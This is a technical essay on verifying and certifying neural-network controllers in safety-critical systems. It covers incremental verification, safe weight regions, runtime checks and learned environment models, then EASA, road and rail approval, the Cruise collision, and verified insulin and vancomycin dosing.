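Verification can also take place during training. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) penalise a neural network whenever the calculated set of states it could reach includes an unsafe one. Their lane-following controller was provably safe for 80 steps, compared with at most 8 for rival methods. However, the proof covers only the first 80 steps of a 500-step drive, and the controller's reward was 214, compared with 326 to 383 for the rivals.

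Both methods rely on a known model of how the cart or car moves. Freezing the policy does nothing to keep that model accurate.

### Reusing the old proof

Most updates change a network's behaviour only slightly, so much of the work behind the old proof may still be useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records how a branch-and-bound verifier split the original problem into cases. After an update, IVAN starts from those cases, leaves out the splits that helped little, and recalculates the bounds with the new weights. Because it recalculates the bounds, a poor choice of cases slows verification but can't make an unsafe network pass.

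Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying them from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The time for one problem fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But after random changes of 10 per cent to every weight, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks. The speed-up therefore depends on the new network resembling the old one, but the guarantee is valid even when it doesn't.

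Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse bounds instead of splits. The old proof contains a range of values for each layer, and any values within one layer's range produce values within the next layer's range. After an update, a verifier can check separately for each layer whether this still holds. If every layer passes, the ranges again form a complete proof.

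The old ranges are often wider than necessary, which leaves room for changes. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the proof allows a unit any value up to 12. When the permitted inputs grow from 1 to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a new bound of 12.4, which is too high. An exact calculation over two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Checking retrained networks took between 4 and 38 per cent of the original time, and checking an unchanged network on a wider range of inputs took between 0.2 and 5 per cent. The times for retrained networks assume that computers check all the parts at once, so the saving in total computing is smaller. The proofs leave out the layers that process the camera image, whose weights they kept fixed. In the worst case, the first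 range fails and the verifier has to start again.

### Marking out safe weights in advance

Engineers can work out which weights would be safe before an update, instead of checking the update afterwards. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights in which every network has the required property. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as a program moves the weights back into the region whenever an update takes them outside it.

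Suppose training changes only the output weights w₁ and w₂ in the small network's output, y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and the hidden units keep their original weights. At most one hidden unit is above zero at a time, and neither exceeds 1, so the output stays within 1.5 as long as w₁ and w₂ are between 0 and 1.5. If a training step would raise a weight to 1.8, the program sets it to 1.5 instead, and the bound still holds without a new proof.

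Loose bounds can make the region too small to be useful. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by w₁ + w₂, which is already 2 with the current weights, so it can't certify even the starting network.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to policies learned by trial and error. An engineer marks every action that could lead to danger in the next step, and the program finds a range for each of the policy's weights. As long as the weights stay within these ranges, the policy never prefers a marked action. In the experiments, an agent crosses small grids, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and then adapts to a new task.

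The guarantee covers only the original task. If the holes move, the adapted policy is proven to avoid their old positions, but not their new ones. Such a guarantee is useful for a warehouse robot that learns a second route while still using the first, but it doesn't protect anyone on the second route.

An outside inspector may also want to confirm, without seeing the weights, that an update stayed within its limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof for this purpose. For GPT-2, an early language model, the proof is 1.7 megabytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to check. The limits apply to the weights rather than to the model's behaviour, so the proof would be most useful where someone has already shown that all weights within the limits are safe.

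### Learning freely behind a fixed check

The runtime check for the water tank doesn't use the controller's weights, so the same proof would still hold if the controller retrained every night or a completely different one replaced it.

The Munich test drives with a deliberately bad planner came close to this, and the BMW stayed safe. The guarantee depends on the environment model staying correct and the check staying in place.

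Anisimov and colleagues warn that such a check can hide forgetting, in which new training erases something the policy used to do well. Suppose the tank's controller once made an unsafe request every 100 minutes and now makes one every five. The water still stays in the tank, but the valve keeps closing and the system depends far more on the check. Operators can detect this by recording how often the check refuses a request, and can return to an earlier version of the controller if refusals become more frequent.

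### Learning the environment model as well

A fixed check has to allow for everything engineers don't know about the machine, which can make it very cautious. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce this caution by dividing the environment model into a part engineers know and a part the system learns from data.

Suppose the tank's valve lets in more water than the controller requests. Engineers know only that the excess is at most 0.2 metres a minute and that it stops when the valve is shut. The highest possible level is now:

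sensor reading + 0.1 + 3 × (inflow + excess)

At a reading of 8.6 metres, the check can permit an inflow of at most 0.23 metres a minute, so it refuses a request for 0.35. Now let a flow meter measure the excess once a minute, with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.06. After n measurements, a cautious upper bound on the excess is:

average + 3 × 0.06 / √n

If the average remains at 0.05, the limits change as follows:

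| Measurements | Upper bound on the excess | Highest permitted inflow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

After 36 measurements, the system has enough data about the valve for the check to accept the request it refused at the start, even though the valve itself has not changed.

The guarantee has also become weaker. If the meter's errors follow a bell curve, each calculated bound has about a 1 in 740 chance of being below the true excess. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which always hold, from probabilistic ones, which hold with a stated probability. The original limit of 0.2 gave a hard guarantee, provided the engineers were right about it, while the learned bound gives a probabilistic one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) explains that certainty isn't possible when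 a system has to learn an unknown safety limit from noisy measurements.

The excess may also vary with the valve setting. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including untried ones. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a robot may enter a state if μ + βσ is below the danger limit, where β sets how cautious the robot is.

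Suppose σ is 0.1 everywhere at first. In a common version of the model, one exact measurement at a setting of 0.2 could reduce σ to 0.025 at a setting of 0.25, but only to 0.08 at 0.4. The permitted region therefore grows outwards from settings the system has already tried. The system needs a starting point that engineers know to be safe. The method in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) recalculates the region after every new sample.

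*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires that a robot visit only places that are safe, that it can reach safely, and that it can get back from. If a rover checked only whether each place was safe, it might drive into a crater with a level floor and never climb out.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly the unknown quantity can vary. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) assumes a fixed limit on its steepness and proves that, with a chosen probability, the safe region keeps growing for as long as growth is possible. In a Gaussian process, a number called the length scale plays a similar role. The valve figures above use a length scale of 0.2. Doubling it reduces σ at a setting of 0.4 from 0.08 to 0.047 without any new measurements. If the real valve varies more sharply than the length scale implies,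 the system will underestimate its uncertainty at settings where it has little data.

### What goes wrong when the disturbance drifts

The tank's learned bound also depends on the excess staying constant. Suppose grit gradually wears the valve, so that the excess starts at 0.05 and grows by 0.001 every minute, reaching 0.15 after 100 minutes. The average of all the measurements is then only about 0.10, because it includes the early ones, and the margin for error has shrunk to 0.018. The check therefore allows for an excess of about 0.118 and permits an inflow of 0.31 at a reading of 8.6. The water could reach 8.7 + 3 × (0.31 + 0.15) = 10.08 metres and overflow.

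More data makes this worse, because the margin keeps shrinking while the average falls further behind the true value.

Using only the latest 16 measurements would help, because the average would lag less and the margin would stay at 0.045. That margin is enough for this drift on average, but a drift five times as fast would use it all. Using so few measurements would also make the check more cautious when nothing is changing. With a steady excess of 0.05, the bound would stay at about 0.095, and the check would again refuse the request for 0.35. Engineers therefore have to assume a limit on how fast the valve can change, and the tank's own data can't prove that the limit will hold in the future.

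### Why an alarm is not a guarantee

A drift detector compares new data with the system's earlier data. Cheng and Yan's detector records the lowest and highest value of selected units inside the network across the collected images, and adds a buffer. During operation, it flags any image that pushes a unit outside its range. Engineers can then widen the range and verify the network again. The detector can still miss an unfamiliar image if each unit stays within its own range, even when the combination of values is new.

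For the tank, a simple detector could raise an alarm whenever a measurement of the excess is above 0.23, three standard deviations above the estimate of 0.05. Suppose the check has just approved an inflow of 0.35 when a piece of grit jams the valve and the excess jumps to 0.2. Each new measurement has about a 31 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, so the alarm takes about three minutes on average. Even an alarm after one minute would come too late, because the valve needs another two minutes to close. By then the water could reach 8.7 + 3 × (0.35 + 0.2) = 10.35 metres.

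The original check would have prevented this overflow, because it allowed for an excess of 0.2 from the beginning. An alarm can be part of a guarantee only if the check already allows for the worst change that could happen before the fallback finishes.

Lowering the detector's threshold from three standard deviations to two would catch the jump sooner, with a 69 per cent chance at each measurement, but it would increase false alarms from about two a day to about 33. Operators who see that many may start to ignore the alarms.

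### Verification inside the control loop

Many self-adapting systems use a loop called MAPE-K, in which the system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses any change, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. In *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues propose adding a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution, where the system has to verify and validate the planned change before the robot adopts it. The proposal comes from RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024.

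One of its planned demonstrations is a robot that takes apart old laptops. If a screw won't turn, the robot might plan to switch tools or apply more force. It would first try the new plan in a digital twin, a simulation the system keeps matched to the real robot. A separate trustworthiness checker would monitor the commands the loop sends to the robot, in case the verification relied on a wrong assumption.

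A robot usually needs to adapt because its model no longer fits the world. A plan could pass a simulation based on the old model and still be dangerous in the new situation, and passing a simulation doesn't prove that a plan is safe. Larsen and colleagues therefore let the robot carry out experiments to learn what has changed. A ship, for example, might steer a zigzag course to measure how it now responds, but only with enough clear water around it. The experiment needs a safety argument before the new model exists, so that argument has to rely on margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty about how the ship will respond.

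Their paper sets out a plan and reports few results. It puts the word "guarantee" in quotation marks because the design can't remove all single points of failure, such as a sensor that supplies wrong information.

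## Approval in transport: aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships

A manufacturer that has proved a property of a neural network may still need an authority's approval before an aircraft or car that relies on the network can carry the public. Aviation authorities have described their likely requirements in the most detail, but their rules for learned functions are still drafts. Road authorities have already allowed vehicles with learned components into traffic, mostly by assessing the vehicle as a whole.

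### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities decide how much evidence to demand for a function based on what its failure would do. Each function gets a development assurance level (DAL), from E (a failure would not affect safety) to A (a failure could destroy the aircraft). At level C, a failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Much of the evidence for conventional software comes from tracing requirements to code, which isn't possible for a learned function.

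The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill this gap with *learning assurance*, which looks for errors in the data, the training process and the finished model. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, the agency expects applicants to define the conditions in which a learned system may operate and to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds, rather than to verify every behaviour.

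One of the uses that Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists is a camera system that detects other aircraft. Under the process EASA proposes, an applicant would have to do roughly the following:

1. Describe what the system is for, who uses it and where it may operate, including the light, the weather and the distance of other aircraft.
2. Collect images and show that they cover those conditions.
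3. Train the network and verify it against its requirements, including rare combinations of conditions.
4. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
5. Monitor the system in service for falling performance and for changes in the data it receives.

Even the first step, defining these conditions, is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers have no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes its own method.

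If the applicant distinguishes four kinds of light, five backgrounds, six distances and eight types of aircraft, there are 960 combinations, and 100,000 test images provide an average of about 104 for each. Even if the network makes no mistakes in one combination, its error rate there could still be nearly 3 per cent by the rule of three. Listing the conditions shows where more images are needed, but the applicant still has to collect them.

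In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

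These levels describe how much a person hands over to the system and are separate from the DAL, which reflects how bad a failure would be. A camera that only warns the pilot of other aircraft is at level 1, but a pilot flying in haze may depend on it completely. EASA warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks that the person have a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system.

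The agency also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. For example, an engineer could use an unqualified AI program to propose a wiring layout if a trusted program then checked the whole layout against the rules. As with a runtime check, most of the assurance work would go into the checker.

### Three drafts and what they say about further learning

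EASA published its first proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation law to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and systems trained by supervised learning or by unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled examples. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

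The concept paper is guidance rather than law, and its technical scope is further ahead. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and level 3. According to mefby, level 3 consists of 3A, where a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where no person is involved and an independent oversight system monitors instead.

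mefby also describes a proposed "net safety benefit". If an AI function demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a reasonable case for this, because refusing a useful warning system also costs lives. But the applicant would have to estimate the benefit before the system has much service experience, and an optimistic estimate would reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed it.

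The third document, ED-324/ARP6983, is a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. Its first issue covers only supervised learning and functions up to DAL C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

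Only the joint standard takes a clear position on learning after deployment, which it excludes. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or neither. This rules out a model that changes between flights, though a manufacturer could still release frozen, verified updates.

EASA doesn't mention learning in service in its announcements of the two documents. The addition of reinforcement learning to the concept paper doesn't imply that EASA permits learning in service, because developers can freeze a policy trained this way before release. EASA expects applicants to control changes to a system and detect drift after deployment, so an unrecorded change to the weights would be hard to reconcile with its approach.

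The FAA said in a 2024 roadmap that it wants to start with low-risk uses of AI, learn from experience with them and draw on industry standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance that adapts existing safety standards to AI.

### Whether anyone has a certificate

Even while rules are still in draft, an authority can approve an individual product by writing special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through such conditions.

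The most likely first case was a system that detects other aircraft. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought it might be certified early in 2026. There is no good public evidence that it has been. EASA's September 2026 paper on its AI work lists guidance, research and the rule proposal, but no certified system. The paper is a policy overview and might have left out a certification, though one would expect the agency to mention such a milestone.

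Researchers have taken learned functions through parts of the conventional approval process. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites demonstrations up to DAL C (moderately critical functions), including a network that classifies runway signs. These demonstrations show that the required documents can be produced for such functions, but they fall short of an authority approving one for passenger flights.

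### A Safety Net, step by step

A *Safety Net* pairs a neural network with a table that corrects the network's mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), builds Safety Nets for two simplified relatives of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. HCAS advises the pilot to turn, and VCAS advises a climb or descent. For each, a lookup table gives the correct advice for every situation on a grid. This table is the specification, and the network is meant to store the same information in less memory.

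The construction has four steps:

1. Train the network on every situation in the lookup table.
2. Run the trained network on every situation and compare its advice with the table.
3. Put each situation where they differ into a correction table, along with the right advice.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest one on the grid. If it is in the correction table, give the stored advice. Otherwise, give the network's advice.

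At every point on the grid, either the network gave the right answer in step 2 or the correction table overrides it, so the combined program agrees with the original table everywhere on the grid. A poor network only makes the correction table longer. The network never receives new data, on which good training results normally wouldn't guarantee good results, because step 4 turns every situation into one from the training data.

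| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation's processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.) The real system updates its advice about once a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

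The paper then matches this construction to EASA's objectives. One requires a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks, but here the difference in performance is zero on the grid. Two other objectives cover verification against requirements, first of the trained network and then of the version that will run on the aircraft. Step 2 provides the evidence for the first, but an applicant should repeat it on the aircraft's own hardware for the second, because a different way of rounding numbers could change a close decision. The mapping is the researchers' own reading of EASA's guidance and doesn't amount to the agency's acceptance.

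The guarantee is weaker between the grid points. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can misplace the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that counts as a near-collision. The original tables interpolate between grid points to reduce such errors. An earlier Safety Net described in the DLR paper used verification tools to check whole regions between grid lines, and covered 304,000 of them at a single pair of aircraft speeds. Any region the tools could not confirm went into the correction table. Checking whole regions gives a stronger guarantee but requires much harder calculations.

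The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. The DLR paper compares its results with the 4 GiB that a table-based version of ACAS X needs, and reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But that figure is for a much larger system, and the original tables hold a score for every possible advisory so that the program can interpolate. The Safety Net keeps only the best advisory and doesn't interpolate. A plain list of the best advisory at every HCAS grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB, less than half of the Safety Net's 4.76 MiB. For VCAS, the list would take 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the Safety Net. The paper estimates that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the list would also shrink, to 17 MiB, if each entry used four bits, which are enough to distinguish nine advisories.

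In these two demonstrations, then, the network isn't needed. It might be worth having in the full ACAS Xu, for which the paper estimates about 1.2 billion situations per network. If each network were again right in 99.65 per cent of them, the 4.2 million exceptions would take about 88 megabytes at 21 bytes each, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for a list with one byte per situation. But the correction tables for 40 such networks would come to 3.5 gigabytes, and the paper gives the memory of a current flight management computer as 512 megabytes. For the tables to fit, the networks could be wrong in only about 0.05 per cent of situations, and nobody has shown that they can learn the full system that accurately.

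A Safety Net that agrees with the table also repeats any mistakes in it. If the table advises a left turn where only a right turn avoids the other aircraft, the Safety Net will also advise left. The applicant therefore needs separate evidence that the table's advice keeps aircraft apart.

The joint standard may not allow a Safety Net for this purpose anyway. The DLR paper says that wrong collision advice could be catastrophic, and functions that critical are above the DAL C limit. The first issue of the standard doesn't provide for an exception when every input has been checked. There seems to be a strong argument for one on the grid, since the limit arguably exists because learned software may behave unexpectedly on new inputs, and checking every input removes that reason.

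### What EASA and Collins Aerospace found

A Safety Net works only if someone can list every situation and the right answer to it. Nobody can do this for a camera that looks for other aircraft, so the applicant has to prove more limited properties. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how far mathematical proof could help.

EASA carried out the project with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, and reported in April 2023. They applied formal methods, supported by statistics, to a neural network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. They concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's certification objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. For example, an engineer might want to prove that stronger vibration never increases the estimated remaining life. This can be checked without knowing the bearing's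 true remaining life.

The project also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs. This is a serious limitation for a camera system, whose input may be millions of pixels. The bearing estimator was also a less demanding test, because mechanics use its output for maintenance on the ground. An authority would probably want considerably more evidence for a function that a pilot relies on in flight.

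### Road vehicles and the safety case

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must alert the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, and must stop if the driver doesn't respond. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. The authority bases such an approval on driving tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents, and doesn't separately certify the neural networks that interpret the sensor data.

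The EU added rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first for small production runs. They give an indicative target of one death in ten million hours of operation. That is a hundred times less strict than Mobileye's proposal, but by the rule of three, confirming it would still take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need more than two years, and the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe before it has such a fleet.

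For this reason, regulators increasingly ask for a *safety case*, an argument that breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. The claim that a car won't run into the vehicle ahead might rest on the proof about following distances, brake tests on wet roads, and measurements of how accurately the sensors judge distance. A reviewer can then challenge each part separately. Claims about the learned parts usually come at the bottom of the argument and rest on test results instead of proofs, so the whole argument can be no stronger than those results.

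UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reporting once vehicles are in service. They planned to put it to a vote in June 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government plans to have the full approval system running in the second half of 2027.

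In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which tests how well software drives. The federal regulator can investigate and seek a recall after something has gone wrong, while states such as California decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads.

### The Cruise collision

A safety case also has to cover what the car does after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

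The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers and found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car's fallback after a side impact was to leave the traffic lane. This is sensible when another car has scraped the door, because a car stopped in the lane may be hit from behind.

The fallback was safe only if nobody was under the car, which the car could not reliably detect. Better classification of collisions would help, but the choice of fallback shouldn't depend on which type of collision is most likely. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury from another vehicle, and that driving off with a person trapped underneath is almost certain to cause one. Staying put is then safer whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 1 in 10,000, so even 99 per cent confidence that the car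 was hit from the side is not enough to justify moving.

A check for legal safety might not have prevented the dragging, because it protects only road users that the car has detected. Once the car had lost track of the pedestrian, a path to the kerb could have looked empty.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. It estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have needed about 30 million test miles without such a crash to rule out even the higher of these rates, far more than its driverless fleet had covered. Analysts might have found the hazard without road testing by asking what could be under or against the car when it stops.

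California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. Cruise later admitted to giving the federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging. An authority that relies on a company's safety case therefore needs its own access to operating data, including the raw recordings.

### Trains and ships

Conventional software, written without machine learning, already keeps trains apart. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers used a formal method called B to develop about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code and prove that it met its specification. The task was easier than driving on an open line, because tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track.

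On an open line, a driverless train would have to detect people and fallen trees itself, and a neural network is the obvious tool. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² takes nearly a kilometre to stop, so the network would have to recognise a person at that distance. The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on a safety case for learned obstacle detection on regional trains. An applicant can keep such a system separate from the signalling, so that a failure to detect an obstacle can't also cause two trains to collide.

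The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Research on verification has begun with the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Krasowski and Althoff translated the rules for two motor vessels meeting in open water into logical formulas, and trained a controller with a runtime check that enforced them. In simulated encounters, the controller always followed these rules and never collided. However, the international rules also require "good seamanship", which is much harder to turn into a formula.

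## Approval in medicine: dosing systems and devices that change

Two patients who take the same dose of a drug may end up with very different amounts of it in their blood, because they differ in weight, age and kidney function. Engineers can test one car and apply the results to another of the same model, since the two brake in nearly the same way, but the environment model for a dosing system has to describe a whole population or fit each patient separately. Either way, the model is only a rough description.

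*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) describes further difficulties with insulin. Meals, exercise, stress and illness change blood sugar unpredictably. Insulin also acts with a delay, so a controller may have to make several more decisions before it can measure the effect of the first. Developers often have few realistic patient records, so they train controllers on virtual patients, who may respond differently from real ones.

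A car can usually stop when something goes wrong. Stopping a dosing system doesn't remove the drug already in the body, and withholding treatment can also injure the patient. A safety property that only sets a maximum dose doesn't protect against undertreatment, because a system that never gave the drug would satisfy it.

### Insulin and the limits of switching off

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar and controls an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, while too little damages organs and can also kill.

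*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tests a learned insulin controller on a simulated patient. The design extends the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller takes over before a learned one can cause harm. In this test, the trusted controller can only turn the pump off.

The switch therefore has to act before too much insulin is in the body. At each step, a program simulates giving the network's proposed dose and then keeping the pump off. If the simulated blood sugar falls below 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the lower end of the safe range, the program rejects the dose and stops the pump.

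Whether the dose check keeps a patient safe depends on how well the model fits her. Suppose her blood sugar is 7 mmol/L and the model predicts that the insulin already delivered, plus the proposed dose, will lower it by 2.5, to 4.5. The dose passes. If she responds 30 per cent more strongly than the model predicts, her blood sugar falls by 3.25, to 3.75, which is too low. Turning the pump off no longer helps, because the insulin has already been delivered. She can eat sugar to raise the level, but the pump can't ensure that she does.

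Phan and colleagues stopped the network's training early so that it would perform badly. Whenever the pump was off, the network kept proposing doses, which were not delivered. The program simulated their effects and retrained the network, penalizing it for each dose the switch would have rejected. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the switch intervened in 250 of the first 400 and in none after that.

The researchers then ran the original and retrained networks from the same 1,000 random starting states. In every run, the original network proposed a dose that the switch would have rejected, while the retrained network never did. By the rule of three, zero failures in 1,000 runs supports a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent per run, but only for patients like the simulated one.

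The average reward per step rose from about 3.8 to 4.8 after retraining. The average total reward rose more, from 824 to 2,402, mostly because the retrained network's runs lasted longer. Each run ended at the first unacceptable dose, and the average run lasted 217 steps with the original network and 500 with the retrained one. The amount of retraining is unclear, because the paper reports 61 updates, but its method updates the network at every step with the pump off, and the pump turned off in at least 250 runs.

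The safety guarantee comes from the switch rather than the retraining and covers only low blood sugar. The reward discourages high blood sugar, but the switch would allow a pump to deliver no insulin at all, which would eventually kill the patient.

### How a rule for one dose can cover every later dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They set out to prove that the concentration never exceeds a chosen limit, however long the treatment lasts.

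Their pharmacokinetic model, which describes how a drug moves through the body, treats the body as a single container. The patient swallows each dose. The drug enters the blood at a rate proportional to the amount not yet absorbed and leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration. After time t, a dose D contributes:

C(D, t) = D k_a / (V (k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

Here k_a is the absorption rate, k_e the elimination rate and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak at time ln(k_a / k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. The contributions of separate doses add up.

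The network has to meet one condition each time it chooses a dose:

current concentration + peak contribution of the new dose ≤ limit

Suppose every dose meets this condition, and the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. When a new dose is due, all earlier doses have peaked, so their combined concentration can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the gap between the current concentration and the limit, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. By induction, the limit holds after any number of doses, much as a barrier function extends a one-step check to unlimited time.

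Suppose the limit is 40 mg per litre, V is 50 litres, k_a is 1 per hour and k_e is 0.1 per hour. Each gram then raises the concentration by at most 15.5 mg per litre, about 2.6 hours after the patient takes it. If the current concentration is 20 mg per litre, the network may give up to 1,290 mg. Twelve hours after that dose, the concentration is about 14.7 mg per litre and the permitted dose rises to about 1,640 mg. The condition is somewhat cautious because it leaves out the old drug that leaves the body while the new dose is absorbed. The first dose would bring the concentration to only about 36 mg per litre.

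Sirman and colleagues divided the proof between two programs. Once the patient's constants are fixed, the exponentials become plain numbers and the condition is linear in the dose. Marabou, a neural network verifier, can then check it for every permitted input. Within 1 per cent of the limit, Marabou checks only that the dose is below a tiny value, which the proof treats as zero. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is used for the induction. But Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

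### Which patients the antibiotic proof covers

The proof applies to patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, have a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre, and start with a concentration within the limit. The induction works for any suitable values of k_a, k_e and V, but Marabou has to check the network again for each new set of values.

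A hospital could avoid most of these repeated checks by testing the network with the smallest volume, fastest absorption and slowest elimination. These values produce the highest peak, so a network that passes with them also passes for patients with less extreme values. The time between doses would still have to exceed the longest time to peak. However, many patients might then receive less of the antibiotic than they need.

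The constants can also change during treatment. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail and k_e drops from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour, the 1,290 mg dose brings the concentration to about 42 mg per litre, above the limit. Vancomycin can itself cause such kidney damage, so a model with a constant elimination rate becomes less reliable as the patient's risk increases.

For severe infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. With the original constants, infusing 1,290 mg over an hour would bring the concentration to about 43 mg per litre. A similar proof should be possible for infusions, but it would need a different formula for the peak concentration.

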